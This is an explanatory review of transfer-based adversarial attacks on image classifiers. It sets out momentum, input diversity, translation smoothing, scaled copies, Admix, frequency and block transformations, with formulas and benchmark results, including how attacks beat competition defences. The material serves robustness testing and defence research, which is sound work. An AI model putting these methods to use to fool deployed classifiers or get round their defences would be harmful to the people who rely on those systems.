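# Input transformations and weight-space methods in transfer-based adversarial attacks

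## What is a transfer attack, and what can be changed in it?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "turtle" or "espresso". An adversarial example is a picture altered very slightly so that a classifier returns the wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that a picture altered to fool one network often fooled another that had a different number of layers or was trained on different images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the fooled networks often return the same wrong label.

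A transfer attack uses this. The attacker computes the adversarial example on a model they have full access to, the surrogate, and then gives the example to a model they cannot inspect, the target. Researchers use such attacks to test how robust a classifier is, and a weak attack makes the classifier seem more robust than it is. Two families of methods build on the same plain attack to strengthen it. Input transformations randomly alter the image while the attacker computes the example, and weight-space methods alter the surrogate.

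### What the attacker knows and may do

A threat model sets out the attacker's knowledge and permitted actions. In a transfer attack, the attacker knows the surrogate's architecture, weights and gradients but none of the target's, and "issues zero queries to the target" (*Defense That Attacks*, 2025). A white-box attacker has full access to the target, while a query-based attacker sends images to the target and adjusts them based on its outputs.

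*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) notes the usual assumption that the attacker can at least collect similar training pictures or a ready-made model for the same task. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) starts from a case where the attacker knows more, having the target's architecture and training set and lacking only its weights.

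The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, limits how much the attacker may change the picture. A digital picture stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Most experiments limit the largest change to any one of these numbers (the $L_\infty$ norm of the change). A budget of 16/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 16, about 6.3% of the scale, as long as it stays between 0 and 255. The attacker may change every number at once, which means 150,528 numbers in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Other experiments limit the $L_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change, which allows a large change in one place if the rest of the picture changes little.

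Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept to budgets of 16 levels or fewer because people see such changes as slight noise or don't notice them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, still use 16/255, while Li and colleagues use 8/255. Success rates on unseen models rise steadily with the budget, so rates from experiments with different budgets should not be compared directly.

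An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. "Targeted" refers to that label, not the target model. Untargeted attacks are easier, but some of their successes are trivial. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs, usually used with 1,000 categories, the model may just mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Wang and colleagues allow 10 steps for an untargeted attack and 300 for a targeted one.

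The success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. For a set $A$ of adversarial examples $x_i^{adv}$ with correct labels $y_i$, and a target $f$,

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. A picture that the target already mislabels before any change would count as a success for free. Careful experiments therefore start only from pictures that every model in the study labels correctly.

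### One step of the attack

A classifier's loss is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attack keeps the weights as they are and adjusts the picture to raise it. Write $f_w$ for the surrogate with weights $w$, $L$ for the loss, $x$ for the clean picture, $y$ for its label and $d_k$ for the change after $k$ steps, with $d_0=0$. The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper, repeats the update

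$$d_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\Big(d_k+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_w(x+d_k),y)\big)\Big).$$

In each step, the attacker first runs a forward pass, feeding $x+d_k$ to the surrogate to compute the loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each of the 150,528 numbers to raise the loss, and how much a small move would raise it. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every number moves up or down by the same small distance $\alpha$. The clip then pulls back any number that has left the budget or the 0–255 scale. One forward pass and one backward pass together make one gradient evaluation, the natural unit for measuring how much computation an attack uses.

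In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, $\alpha$ is 1.6/255. A value that starts at 100 and receives a plus sign at every step increases by 1.6 levels each time and reaches 116 after ten steps. Kurakin and colleagues had used steps of one level, and took 20 steps with a budget of 16.

The update uses only the sign of the gradient because, if the loss were a linear function of the picture, moving every number as far as the limit allows in the direction of its gradient's sign would increase the loss the most. The older one-step method, FGSM, makes this move, with size $\epsilon$. Since the loss is not really linear, I-FGSM takes smaller steps and recomputes the direction after each. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) uses the I-FGSM update as its baseline, under the name "Vanilla Transfer Attack". Projected gradient descent (PGD),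 another common name in this literature, is I-FGSM from a random starting point within the budget.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed one thing. Their method (MI-FGSM, or MI for short) steps along an accumulated gradient $g$ instead of the current one:

$$g_{k+1}=\mu\, g_k+\frac{\nabla_x L(f_w(x+d_k),y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(f_w(x+d_k),y)\rVert_1},\qquad d_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(d_k+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})\big).$$

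Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale. The decay factor $\mu$ controls how much weight past gradients keep. At $\mu=0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM, and at $\mu=1$ all past gradients count equally. Dong and colleagues found the best transfer near $\mu=1$. Because the update uses only the sign of the accumulated sum, an average would give the same step.

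Suppose the scaled gradients at one pixel value over four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −1 (in arbitrary units). I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With $\mu=1$, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3. These are all positive, so the value rises at every step, by 6.4 levels in total.

### Why success on the surrogate does not carry over

Wang and colleagues computed examples on a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and tried them on other classifiers. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks with different layouts, and ViT is a vision transformer, a quite different design. The success rates, in percent, include these:

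| Classifier under attack | FGSM (one step) | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |

I-FGSM almost always fools its own surrogate, but only about one in thirteen of its examples fools the vision transformer. The single-step attack fools the surrogate half the time, yet it does better than I-FGSM on all three unseen networks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already noticed in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat worse. Dong and colleagues found that success on unseen networks gradually fell as they raised the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten.

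The usual explanation is overfitting. The attack increases the surrogate's loss, which differs from the target's. Networks with similar training have similar but not identical boundaries between classes, and around any image there may be small regions where one network errs and the others do not. Many small, greedy steps lead into such regions. Following a suggestion by Dong and colleagues, *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) compares the attack to ordinary training. The adversarial example corresponds to the parameters, the surrogate to the training data and the target to the test data, so a perfect score on one surrogate is like a perfect score on a training set of size one.

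Adversarial examples can fail to transfer even between models with the same architecture. In *LGV* (2022), by Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, plain I-FGSM examples from one ResNet-50 fooled a separately trained ResNet-50 only 45.3% of the time.

The overfitting is only partial, since some examples do transfer. In the 2013 experiments on handwritten digits, examples made on a small network with two layers of 100 units fooled that network every time and a version with 200 units per layer 6.6% of the time. Stronger random noise fooled the larger version 0% of the time. Some part of the change therefore exploits a weakness that the networks share, and the practical problem is to enlarge that part.

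It is not fully settled why momentum helps. Dong and colleagues found that successive steps point in more similar directions with momentum, and they argue that this steadiness carries the attack out of the pockets. They also mention that steps that don't cancel each other add up to a larger total change, as in the pixel example above, and that a larger change may transfer better for that reason alone.

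Momentum helped little against defended targets. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, it raised the success rate on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 from 4.1% to only 7.8%. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to a classifier's training data so that it learns to label them correctly. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) presented the variant used for this target, in which some of those examples come from other models. Surrogates can also be either standard, meaning trained on clean images, or robust, meaning trained on adversarial examples.

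### One objective for both kinds of method

If the trouble is fitting a single function, the remedy is to attack many. Nearly everything in this field is a variation on one problem:

$$\max_{\lVert d\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{T,\,w}\Big[L\big(f_w(T(x+d)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker looks for the change $d$, within the budget, that maximises the average loss over randomly drawn transformations $T$ and weights $w$. In the plain attack, $T$ does nothing and $w$ has a single value. Input transformations vary $T$. For example, input diversity (DI) randomly resizes and pads the picture at each step. Weight-space methods vary $w$, as in LGV (Large Geometric Vicinity), which collects sets of weights during a few extra training epochs and attacks them in turn. Momentum changes the optimiser, the procedure that searches for $d$, but not the objective.

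The argument for averaging over weights is fairly rigorous when the surrogate shares the target's architecture. Training starts from random weights and takes the pictures in random order, so to an outsider the target's final weights are a random draw, as Gubri and colleagues put it in their 2020 paper. Knowing the training data narrows the draw to what statisticians call a posterior distribution. The best adversarial example is then the one that does the most damage on average over that distribution, whereas the plain attack relies on a single guess at the weights. If the architecture is unknown, the attacker has to average over architectures as well, and the true one may not be among the candidates.

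The case for transformations is looser. Li and colleagues point out that classifiers preprocess pictures differently, so the same file reaches them in different forms. Xie and colleagues, who introduced input diversity in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), hypothesize that an example that still fools a network after small transformations lies in a broader region of error, where other networks are more likely to err too.

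Attackers cannot compute the average exactly, so they estimate it by sampling transformations. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) drew new transformations at every step and took the gradient through them. They wanted an object that stays adversarial when photographed, and a classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They had full access to that classifier, so the experiment shows that averaging over $T$ yields robustness to $T$, but not that it yields transfer to an unseen model.

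Li and colleagues add random noise to both the input, as their $T$, and the weights. On a ResNet-50 surrogate, without retraining, they report a 17.05% increase in the average success rate over noise on the weights alone. Averaging over $M$ sets of weights and $S$ inputs takes $M\times S$ gradient evaluations per step. Gubri and colleagues (2020) avoid the extra evaluations from multiple sets of weights by using one set at each step and moving to the next set at the following step. One attack can therefore need many times more computation than another with the same number of steps.

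The division between $T$ and $w$ is not clean, because $f_w$ applied after $T$ is itself a new function of the picture. Lin and colleagues base their method on this idea, which they call model augmentation. Any transformation that leaves the loss about the same turns one surrogate into another without further training. The equivalence is exact for the transformation they use, which makes copies of the picture with all values divided by 2, 4 and so on. A network's first layer multiplies the pixel values by weights, so halving the pixels has the same effect as halving those weights. Resizing and padding generally have no exact counterpart in an ordinary convolutional network, since the matching filter would have to differ from place to place. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) also treats input transformations as an implicit ensemble of models. Conversely,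 Gubri and colleagues observe in the LGV paper that random noise on the weights amounts, to a first approximation, to structured noise on the input gradient.

Papers also often label methods "test-time", meaning that the attacker applies them while computing the example, after the surrogate's training is over. The 2020 paper by Gubri and colleagues uses the word in this sense and also rules out "test-time feedback", by which it means queries to the target. Readers may infer that a test-time technique involves the target, because in most of machine learning test time is when a finished model receives new inputs. Input diversity and momentum are test-time techniques, whereas LGV requires extra training beforehand. The label does not distinguish changes to $T$ from changes to $w$, since a method can change $w$ without any training, as Li and colleagues do by adding noise to the weights of a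 ready-made surrogate.

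## What does input diversity do, and how much does it add?

Input diversity (DI) changes only the input used to compute each gradient in the plain attack. With probability $p$, the attacker replaces the image with a randomly resized and padded copy before computing the gradient on the surrogate. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* took the idea from data augmentation, which resizes, crops or rotates training images to keep a network from overfitting to them. If an adversarial example overfits its surrogate, random transformations might reduce that overfitting too.

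### One step, with real sizes

In the notation of the plain attack, the update becomes

$$d_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\Big(d_k+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_w(T(x+d_k;\,p)),y)\big)\Big),$$

where $T(\cdot\,;p)$ transforms the picture with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it alone. The pictures in the 2018 experiments measure 299 by 299 pixels. The transformation draws a whole number from 299 to 329, resizes the picture to a square of that size, and places it at a random position in a frame of 330 by 330, filling the rest with zeros.

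If the randomly drawn size is 312 pixels, the frame has 18 spare columns and 18 spare rows, which allows 19 × 19 = 361 positions. If 7 of the spare columns fall on the left and 4 of the spare rows on top, a pixel from row 100, column 100 of the original moves to about row 108, column 111. Across all sizes and positions, there are 11,439 possible copies. The surrogate can process the larger frame because convolutional networks of this kind apply the same filters everywhere and average the results before classifying the image.

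The attacker needs a gradient for the original pixels, so the backward pass has to run through the padding and the resizing. Suppose the image is a single row of four pixels, 10, 20, 30, 40, and resizing copies the nearest pixel. Enlarging the row to five pixels gives 10, 10, 20, 30, 40, and adding one zero of padding on the left gives 0, 10, 10, 20, 30, 40. Suppose the surrogate's gradient for these six values is 5, 2, −3, 4, −1, 6. The 5 is ignored because it belongs to the padding, which the attacker cannot alter. The first pixel appears twice, so its gradient is 2 − 3 = −1. The other three pixels have gradients of 4, −1 and 6. Moving each pixel one level in the direction of its gradient's sign changes the row to 9, 21, 29, 41. The attacker then discards the transformed copy and draws a new random transformation for the next step.

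With $p=0.5$, a ten-step attack transforms the image five times on average. In 89% of attacks it does so three to seven times, and in about one attack in a thousand it never does. With $p=0$, the attack reduces to I-FGSM, or to MI-FGSM if it also uses momentum.

DI still needs one gradient evaluation per step, whereas the method of Athalye and colleagues averages over many transformations before each step. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), a benchmark of transfer attacks, notes that any random transformation of this kind works better when the attacker averages several copies per step, but it uses a single copy to save computation. Xie and colleagues also tried rotation and flipping, and report, without giving figures, that resizing and padding transferred best.

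### How much it adds on unseen networks

The main experiment used 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all seven networks in the study labelled correctly. Four had standard training: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. The other three had ensemble adversarial training. The budget was 15 levels and the step size was one level. The attacks ran for 18 or 19 steps, and because $p$ was 0.5, about nine of those steps used a transformed copy.

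In the first part of the experiment, the attacker used each standard network in turn as the only surrogate. In the second, the attacker used six of the seven networks together by averaging their logits (the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities), then tested the examples on the seventh. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

| Attack | One surrogate: the surrogate itself | One surrogate: standard targets | One surrogate: adversarially trained targets | Six surrogates: the networks attacked | Six surrogates: standard target | Six surrogates: adversarially trained target |
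|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.2 | 15.6 | 3.3 | 96.7 | 34.7 | 12.3 |
| DI | 98.7 | 36.9 | 6.6 | 90.9 | 63.4 | 33.9 |
| Momentum | 99.3 | 41.4 | 10.7 | 96.8 | 64.4 | 21.6 |
| DI with momentum | 98.7 | 65.3 | 18.5 | 92.1 | 78.2 | 42.8 |

With one surrogate and standard targets, DI adds about 21 points to the plain attack and 24 points to the attack with momentum. The gains from DI and momentum hardly overlap here, which fits the paper's view that the two techniques reduce overfitting in different ways. DI's gain also depends on the surrogate. DI alone adds 16 points on average with Inception-v3 and 32 with ResNet-152.

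Against adversarially trained targets, DI alone raises the success rate only from 3.3% to 6.6%, which is below the single-step attack's 7.4%. Adding momentum raises it to 18.5%. Rates are much higher only with six surrogates, where DI alone beats momentum alone by 12 points. That setting favors the attacker more than it appears to, because the six surrogates always include two other adversarially trained networks.

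DI also helps without the sign-based update. When Xie and colleagues added it to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different loss and optimiser, the attack's average success on standard targets rose from 9.0% to 22.5%.

*Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gain from DI on standard targets but a larger one on adversarially trained targets. It tested DI with momentum on 1,000 pictures, using three of the same surrogates, a budget of 16 levels and ten steps. Adding DI to momentum raised the success rate on standard targets by 18 points, compared with 23 for the same pairs of networks in the 2018 paper. On adversarially trained targets, the gain was 14 points, compared with 6. Zhang and colleagues checked only that their surrogates labelled the clean pictures correctly, so the adversarially trained targets may have mislabelled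 some pictures even without an attack. Counting those errors as successes would raise the rates both with and without DI, so they don't obviously explain the larger gain.

### The cost on the surrogate

DI makes the attack slightly worse at fooling the surrogates, the networks the attacker uses to compute it. The drop is half a point with one surrogate but about five points with six, because a single change to the picture has to fool all six and the transformed copies make that even harder.

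Xie and colleagues varied $p$ from 0 to 1 in the six-surrogate setting. As $p$ rose, the attack succeeded more often on the held-out network and less often on the surrogates. A small $p$ was enough for a large gain on the held-out network, with only a small loss on the surrogates. At $p=1$ the attack never computes a gradient on the untransformed image, even though the attacker submits the image untransformed. They recommend $p=1$ when the target is unlike any available network, and a moderate value when it may be one of the surrogates.

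Increasing the number of steps from 15 to 31 made DI alone transfer better to every kind of target, whereas the plain attack transfers worse with more steps. With momentum added, the extra steps gave no further improvement against adversarially trained targets. The advantage of adding momentum to DI also shrank as the steps increased, so part of momentum's contribution in the table depends on the small number of steps used there.

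### From defence to attack

Random resizing and padding began as a defence. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each picture to between 299 and 330 pixels and padded it to 331 before passing it to a trained classifier. The classifier needed no retraining, and its accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 2.7 points.

Multi-step attacks computed on the undefended network nearly always failed against this defence. Carlini-Wagner examples reduced the accuracy of an undefended Inception-v3 to 0%, and adding the random layers raised it to 96.9%. Single-step examples remained more effective. At a budget of 10 levels, the defence raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%. In another test, the defence only enlarged the picture from 330 pixels to 331, and accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 2.6% to 97.8%. The attack must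 therefore depend on a very exact alignment between the picture and the network's filters.

The same paper also tested a stronger attacker who knew about the defence and computed each example jointly over 21 fixed combinations of size and position. Carlini-Wagner examples made this way lowered the defended Inception-v3's accuracy to 62.9%, compared with 96.9% for ordinary ones. DI is similar to this attack, but it makes one random draw per step instead of using 21 fixed combinations, and it targets a different network instead of a randomised version of the same one.

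According to Zhang and colleagues, the transformation lowers the loss and helps the defender when it is placed in front of the target, but gives the attacker a harder version of the problem to solve when it is placed in front of the surrogate.

### The 73.0% result

The defence placed second out of 107 in a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret pictures, with budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels. The best untargeted attack, from Dong's team, used momentum for ten steps on eight networks at once.

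Xie and colleagues rebuilt the winning attack, added DI with $p=0.4$, and tested both versions on the three best defences and three of the organisers' baseline networks. In these tests, DI with momentum had an average success rate of 73.0%, 6.6 points higher than the winning attack's 66.4%.

| Target | Momentum (the winning attack) | DI with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| First-placed defence (removes noise with a trained network) | 14.9 | 20.0 |
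| Second-placed defence (random resizing and padding) | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| Third-placed defence (compression, rotation, shifting, zooming) | 46.6 | 64.4 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 95.4 | 92.4 |
| Inception-v3, standard | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| Average | 66.4 | 73.0 |

The average combines a small loss on the three baseline networks with a large gain on the three defences. With DI, the attack does a few points worse on each baseline network, but these were among the eight networks that the attacker used as surrogates, so these are not transfer results. On the defences, the average gain is nearly 16 points. The largest gain, 24 points, is against the defence that uses the same transformation as the attack, where one would expect DI to do best. The gain of almost 18 points against the third-placed defence, which uses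 a different mix of transformations, is better evidence that DI helps more generally. Against the trained noise remover, DI without momentum did best, at 22.7%.

The 73.0% is also not comparable to the contest's own scores. The winning attack scored 78% in the contest, but that score covers all the defences, most of which were weaker than the top three.

### Why it might work

Xie and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial examples that survive small transformations lie in broader regions of error. A broader region helps the attacker only if other networks share it. Xie and colleagues suggest that they do, because networks trained on the same dataset, here ImageNet, may learn decision boundaries of similar shape. They left testing this for future work.

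An experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears on the claim about small transformations. They generated 1,000 examples on Inception-v3 with each of three attacks, then rotated, scaled or shifted the examples and fed them back to the same network. The loss of the I-FGSM examples dropped steeply, while the loss of the DI examples changed slowly. Before the transformations, the DI examples had the lowest loss of the three sets, so DI seems to trade some loss on the surrogate for greater stability under transformation. The experiment does not test whether the loss is also stable on other networks. Every network in the 2018 study was trained on ImageNet, so its results cannot show whether DI examples transfer because the networks share a training set.

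### Larger sizes and several copies at once

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2021) keeps DI's random resizing and padding but removes its limits on them. Zou, Pan and colleagues argue that DI has to stay near 330 pixels because it gives the surrogate a larger image than usual, and a much larger one would distort the network's output. Their resized-diverse-inputs method shrinks the padded frame back to 299 pixels before passing it to the surrogate, which allows frames of up to 500 pixels. It also transforms the image at every step instead of with probability $p$.

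The last resize makes this version shrink the picture, whereas original DI enlarges it by up to 10%. For example, if the frame is 500 pixels wide and the randomly drawn picture width is 400, the picture ends up about 239 pixels wide inside a 299-pixel frame. Later papers often use "DI" to mean the shrinking version. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) does, and it attributes the harm that DI does on robust surrogates more to the resizing than to the shift in position.

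The diversity-ensemble method makes five such copies at each step, with frames of 340, 380, 420, 460 and 500 pixels. The surrogate processes all five, and the attacker takes a weighted average of the logits and computes the gradient from a single loss on that average. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the method as an ensemble over inputs, with the surrogate unchanged. Each step requires five gradient evaluations, compared with one for DI.

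Both methods depend on translation-invariant smoothing, which blurs the gradient with a 15-by-15 filter before each step. In tests by Zou and colleagues, success on other networks fell without the blur as the frame grew from 320 pixels to 500, but with the blur it rose until the frame reached about 520. They attribute the rise to stripes of zeros in the gradients of resized pictures. The stripes grow more numerous with the frame size and, they argue, keep the blur from wiping out useful detail. Shrinking by nearest-pixel copying would produce such stripes, since it skips whole rows and columns, and a skipped pixel receives no gradient. The evidence that the stripes improve transfer is that these trends match, and no experiment in the paper isolates their effect.

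The test used four standard surrogates, one at a time, and six defended targets, including the three best defences of the 2017 contest. All attacks used momentum and smoothing, with a perturbation budget of 16 levels and ten steps. Average success was 49.7% with DI, 58.4% with resized-diverse-inputs and 70.7% with the diversity-ensemble. Resized-diverse-inputs improved on DI by almost 9 points without extra gradient evaluations. The diversity-ensemble added another 12 points but took five times the computation. The paper has no run of DI with five copies per step, so it is unclear how much of this second gain comes from the range of sizes and how much from plain averaging.

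When the attacker computed the examples on all four surrogates together, DI reached 82.3% and resized-diverse-inputs reached 82.7%, so the advantage of resized-diverse-inputs over DI shrank to 0.4 percentage points. The diversity-ensemble still reached 90.3%.

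## What do the later input transformations do differently?

Where input diversity resizes and pads the picture, later methods shift it, darken it, mix in other pictures, disturb its frequencies, cut it into blocks or bend it. The rest of the attack stays almost the same. Write $z=x+d_k$ for the picture as it stands at step $k$. The attacker makes $N$ altered copies $T_1(z),\dots,T_N(z)$, keeps the original label for all of them, and computes

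$$\bar g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_z L\big(f_w(T_i(z)),y\big).$$

The momentum update then uses $\bar g$ in place of the single gradient. DI is the case $N=1$.

A useful transformation keeps the loss similar but changes the direction of the gradient, and these two requirements conflict. The surrogate must still classify the object correctly, or the gradient will have little to do with the correct class. But if a transformation left the loss exactly the same for every possible picture, the copy and the original would have the same loss as a function of $z$, and therefore the same gradient, so averaging them would add nothing.

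### Shifting the picture, or blurring the gradient

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, started from the defences that earlier attacks could not fool. They drew attention maps, which mark the parts of a picture that a network relies on, for three standard networks and four defended ones. The standard networks had similar maps, while the defended ones relied on other regions. An adversarial example fitted to the surrogate's regions may therefore miss the regions that matter to a defended target. To loosen that fit, Dong and colleagues maximise a weighted loss over shifted copies,

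$$\max_{\lVert d\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i=-r}^{r}\sum_{j=-r}^{r}a_{ij}\,L\big(f_w(T_{ij}(x+d)),y\big),$$

where $T_{ij}$ moves the picture by $i$ pixels in one direction and $j$ in the other, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight of that copy.

With shifts of up to 7 pixels, this would take 225 gradient evaluations per step. A shortcut reduces them to one. For each copy, the attacker needs the gradient at the shifted picture, moved back by the same distance. If the gradient at the shifted picture is nearly the same as at the unshifted one, the attacker can compute it once, move it by every distance and add up the results:

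$$\bar g\approx\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla_z L(f_w(z),y)\big)=K*\nabla_z L(f_w(z),y).$$

The star stands for convolution, and the kernel $K$ is a small square grid of weights. Each pixel's gradient becomes a weighted average of the gradients around it. In practice, the attacker gives the surrogate the unaltered picture and blurs the gradient that comes back. Dong and colleagues considered a uniform kernel and two others whose weights fall with distance from the center so that the attack still works on the unshifted picture.

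If a row of five pixels has gradients 4, −1, −1, 5 and −2, a kernel of ¼, ½ and ¼ blurs them to 1.75, 0.25, 0.5, 1.75 and 0.25. Without the blur, the pixel values would move up, down, down, up and down, but with it they all move up. The method thus replaces fine speckle with broader patches.

The derivation's weak point is its assumption that the gradient stays in place when the picture moves. The paper supports this by showing that the loss of four networks hardly changes when the picture moves a little. But if shifts did not change the loss at all, moving the picture three pixels to the right would move the gradient by the same amount. Moving it back would then give the original gradient, with no blur. The case for the blur is therefore mainly experimental. Dong and colleagues' best attack fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average.

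### Darker copies and traces of other pictures

The scaled copies of Lin and colleagues change brightness instead of position. The attacker averages the gradients of the copies:

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\nabla_z L\big(f_w(z/2^i),y\big).$$

With the usual $m=5$, a pixel value of 100 enters the surrogate as 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. To check that networks tolerate this scaling, Lin and colleagues multiplied 1,000 pictures by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and measured the average loss on four networks. The loss stayed roughly constant for factors between 0.1 and 1.3. The darkest of the five copies has a factor of 1/16, or about 0.06, which is below the range they tested.

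All the transformations so far work on a single picture. In *Admix*, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) wanted to add information from other classes. They started from mixup, a training technique that averages two pictures and their labels. When they used mixup directly in an attack with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, success on the surrogate fell from 100% to 71.8% and transfer hardly changed. The success rate on Inception-v4, for example, went from 43.6% to 44.2%. They suggest that mixup takes too much from the second picture, and that the mixed label pulls the gradient towards a class unrelated to the attack.

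Admix therefore adds only a faint trace of the second picture and keeps the first picture's label. For a set $X'$ of $m_2$ pictures from other classes, the attacker computes

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{m_1m_2}\sum_{x'\in X'}\sum_{i=0}^{m_1-1}\nabla_z L\big(f_w(\gamma_i\,(z+\eta\,x')),y\big),\qquad \gamma_i=\frac{1}{2^i}.$$

Admix adds the other picture at a strength of $\eta = 0.2$. If a pixel is 100 in the attacked picture and 200 in the added one, the sum is $100 + 0.2 \times 200 = 140$, and the surrogate receives copies in which that pixel is 140, 70, 35, 17.5 and 8.75. At $\eta = 0$, Admix reduces to the scaled-copy attack, so only its improvement over that attack can be attributed to mixing.

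That lead appears in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16 levels, ten steps and momentum. They attacked each of four standard networks. The table gives the success rates, in percent, averaged over the other three standard networks and over three networks with ensemble adversarial training.

| Transformation | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
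|---|---|---|
| Input diversity | 65.0 | 21.7 |
| Translation smoothing | 50.9 | 25.0 |
| Scaled copies | 73.2 | 38.2 |
| Admix | 82.7 | 44.6 |

Admix's success rate is 9.5 points higher than that of scaled copies on standard targets and 6.5 points higher on adversarially trained ones. Some of this gain may come from averaging more copies, since Admix averages 15 gradients per step and scaled copies average five. Translation smoothing has the lowest success rate on standard targets but beats DI on adversarially trained ones, as expected of a method developed to attack defences.

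### Frequencies

Long, Zhang and colleagues introduced spectrum simulation in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (2022). Like Lin and colleagues, they treat a transformed picture as a stand-in for a different model, but they argue that transformations such as resizing and shifting produce stand-ins that are too similar. Their attack uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The attacker adds random noise to the picture, converts it to waves, randomly changes the strength of each wave and converts the result back. Changing a single wave alters pixels all over the picture. The attacker then computes the surrogate's loss on the rebuilt picture and follows the gradient back through both conversions to the original pixels. Experiments usually average the gradients from 20 such copies per step.

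Long and colleagues propose a "spectrum saliency map" to indicate how much the stand-in models differ, and prove that their transformation leads to diverse maps. The proof concerns variety among the stand-ins, and only the attack results can show whether any of them resembles an unseen target.

### Blocks

Resizing a picture, darkening it or shifting its frequencies applies the same change to the whole picture. In *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) instead cut the picture at random into a 3 by 3 grid of blocks and give each block one of ten transformations, chosen at random: a vertical or horizontal shift, a vertical or horizontal flip, a half-turn, scaling, added noise, resizing, a change in frequencies, or dropout, which blanks random values. A dog's head might end up upside down and its legs darker, but the head is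 still at one end and the legs are still underneath. Wang, Zhang and Zhang call this arrangement of the block centres the structure of the picture. At each step, the attacker averages the surrogate's gradients over 20 pictures transformed this way.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives up that arrangement. Its method, block shuffle and rotation, moves the blocks to random places and rotates them. The reasoning again concerns attention. With earlier input transformations, the attention maps of different networks disagree, which Wang, He and colleagues believe limits transfer. Shuffling is meant to make the maps agree more. The attacker usually cuts the picture into four blocks and rotates each by up to 24 degrees, again with 20 copies per step.

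*Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, ICCV 2025) combines block-wise changes with moving the whole picture. Networks can usually recognise an object wherever it appears, so Zhou and colleagues want the attack to cover the surrogate's response at many positions and sizes. DI's random padding already moves the whole picture, and block shuffling moves pieces of it much further, so their criticism that existing methods usually leave the object where it is is only partly fair.

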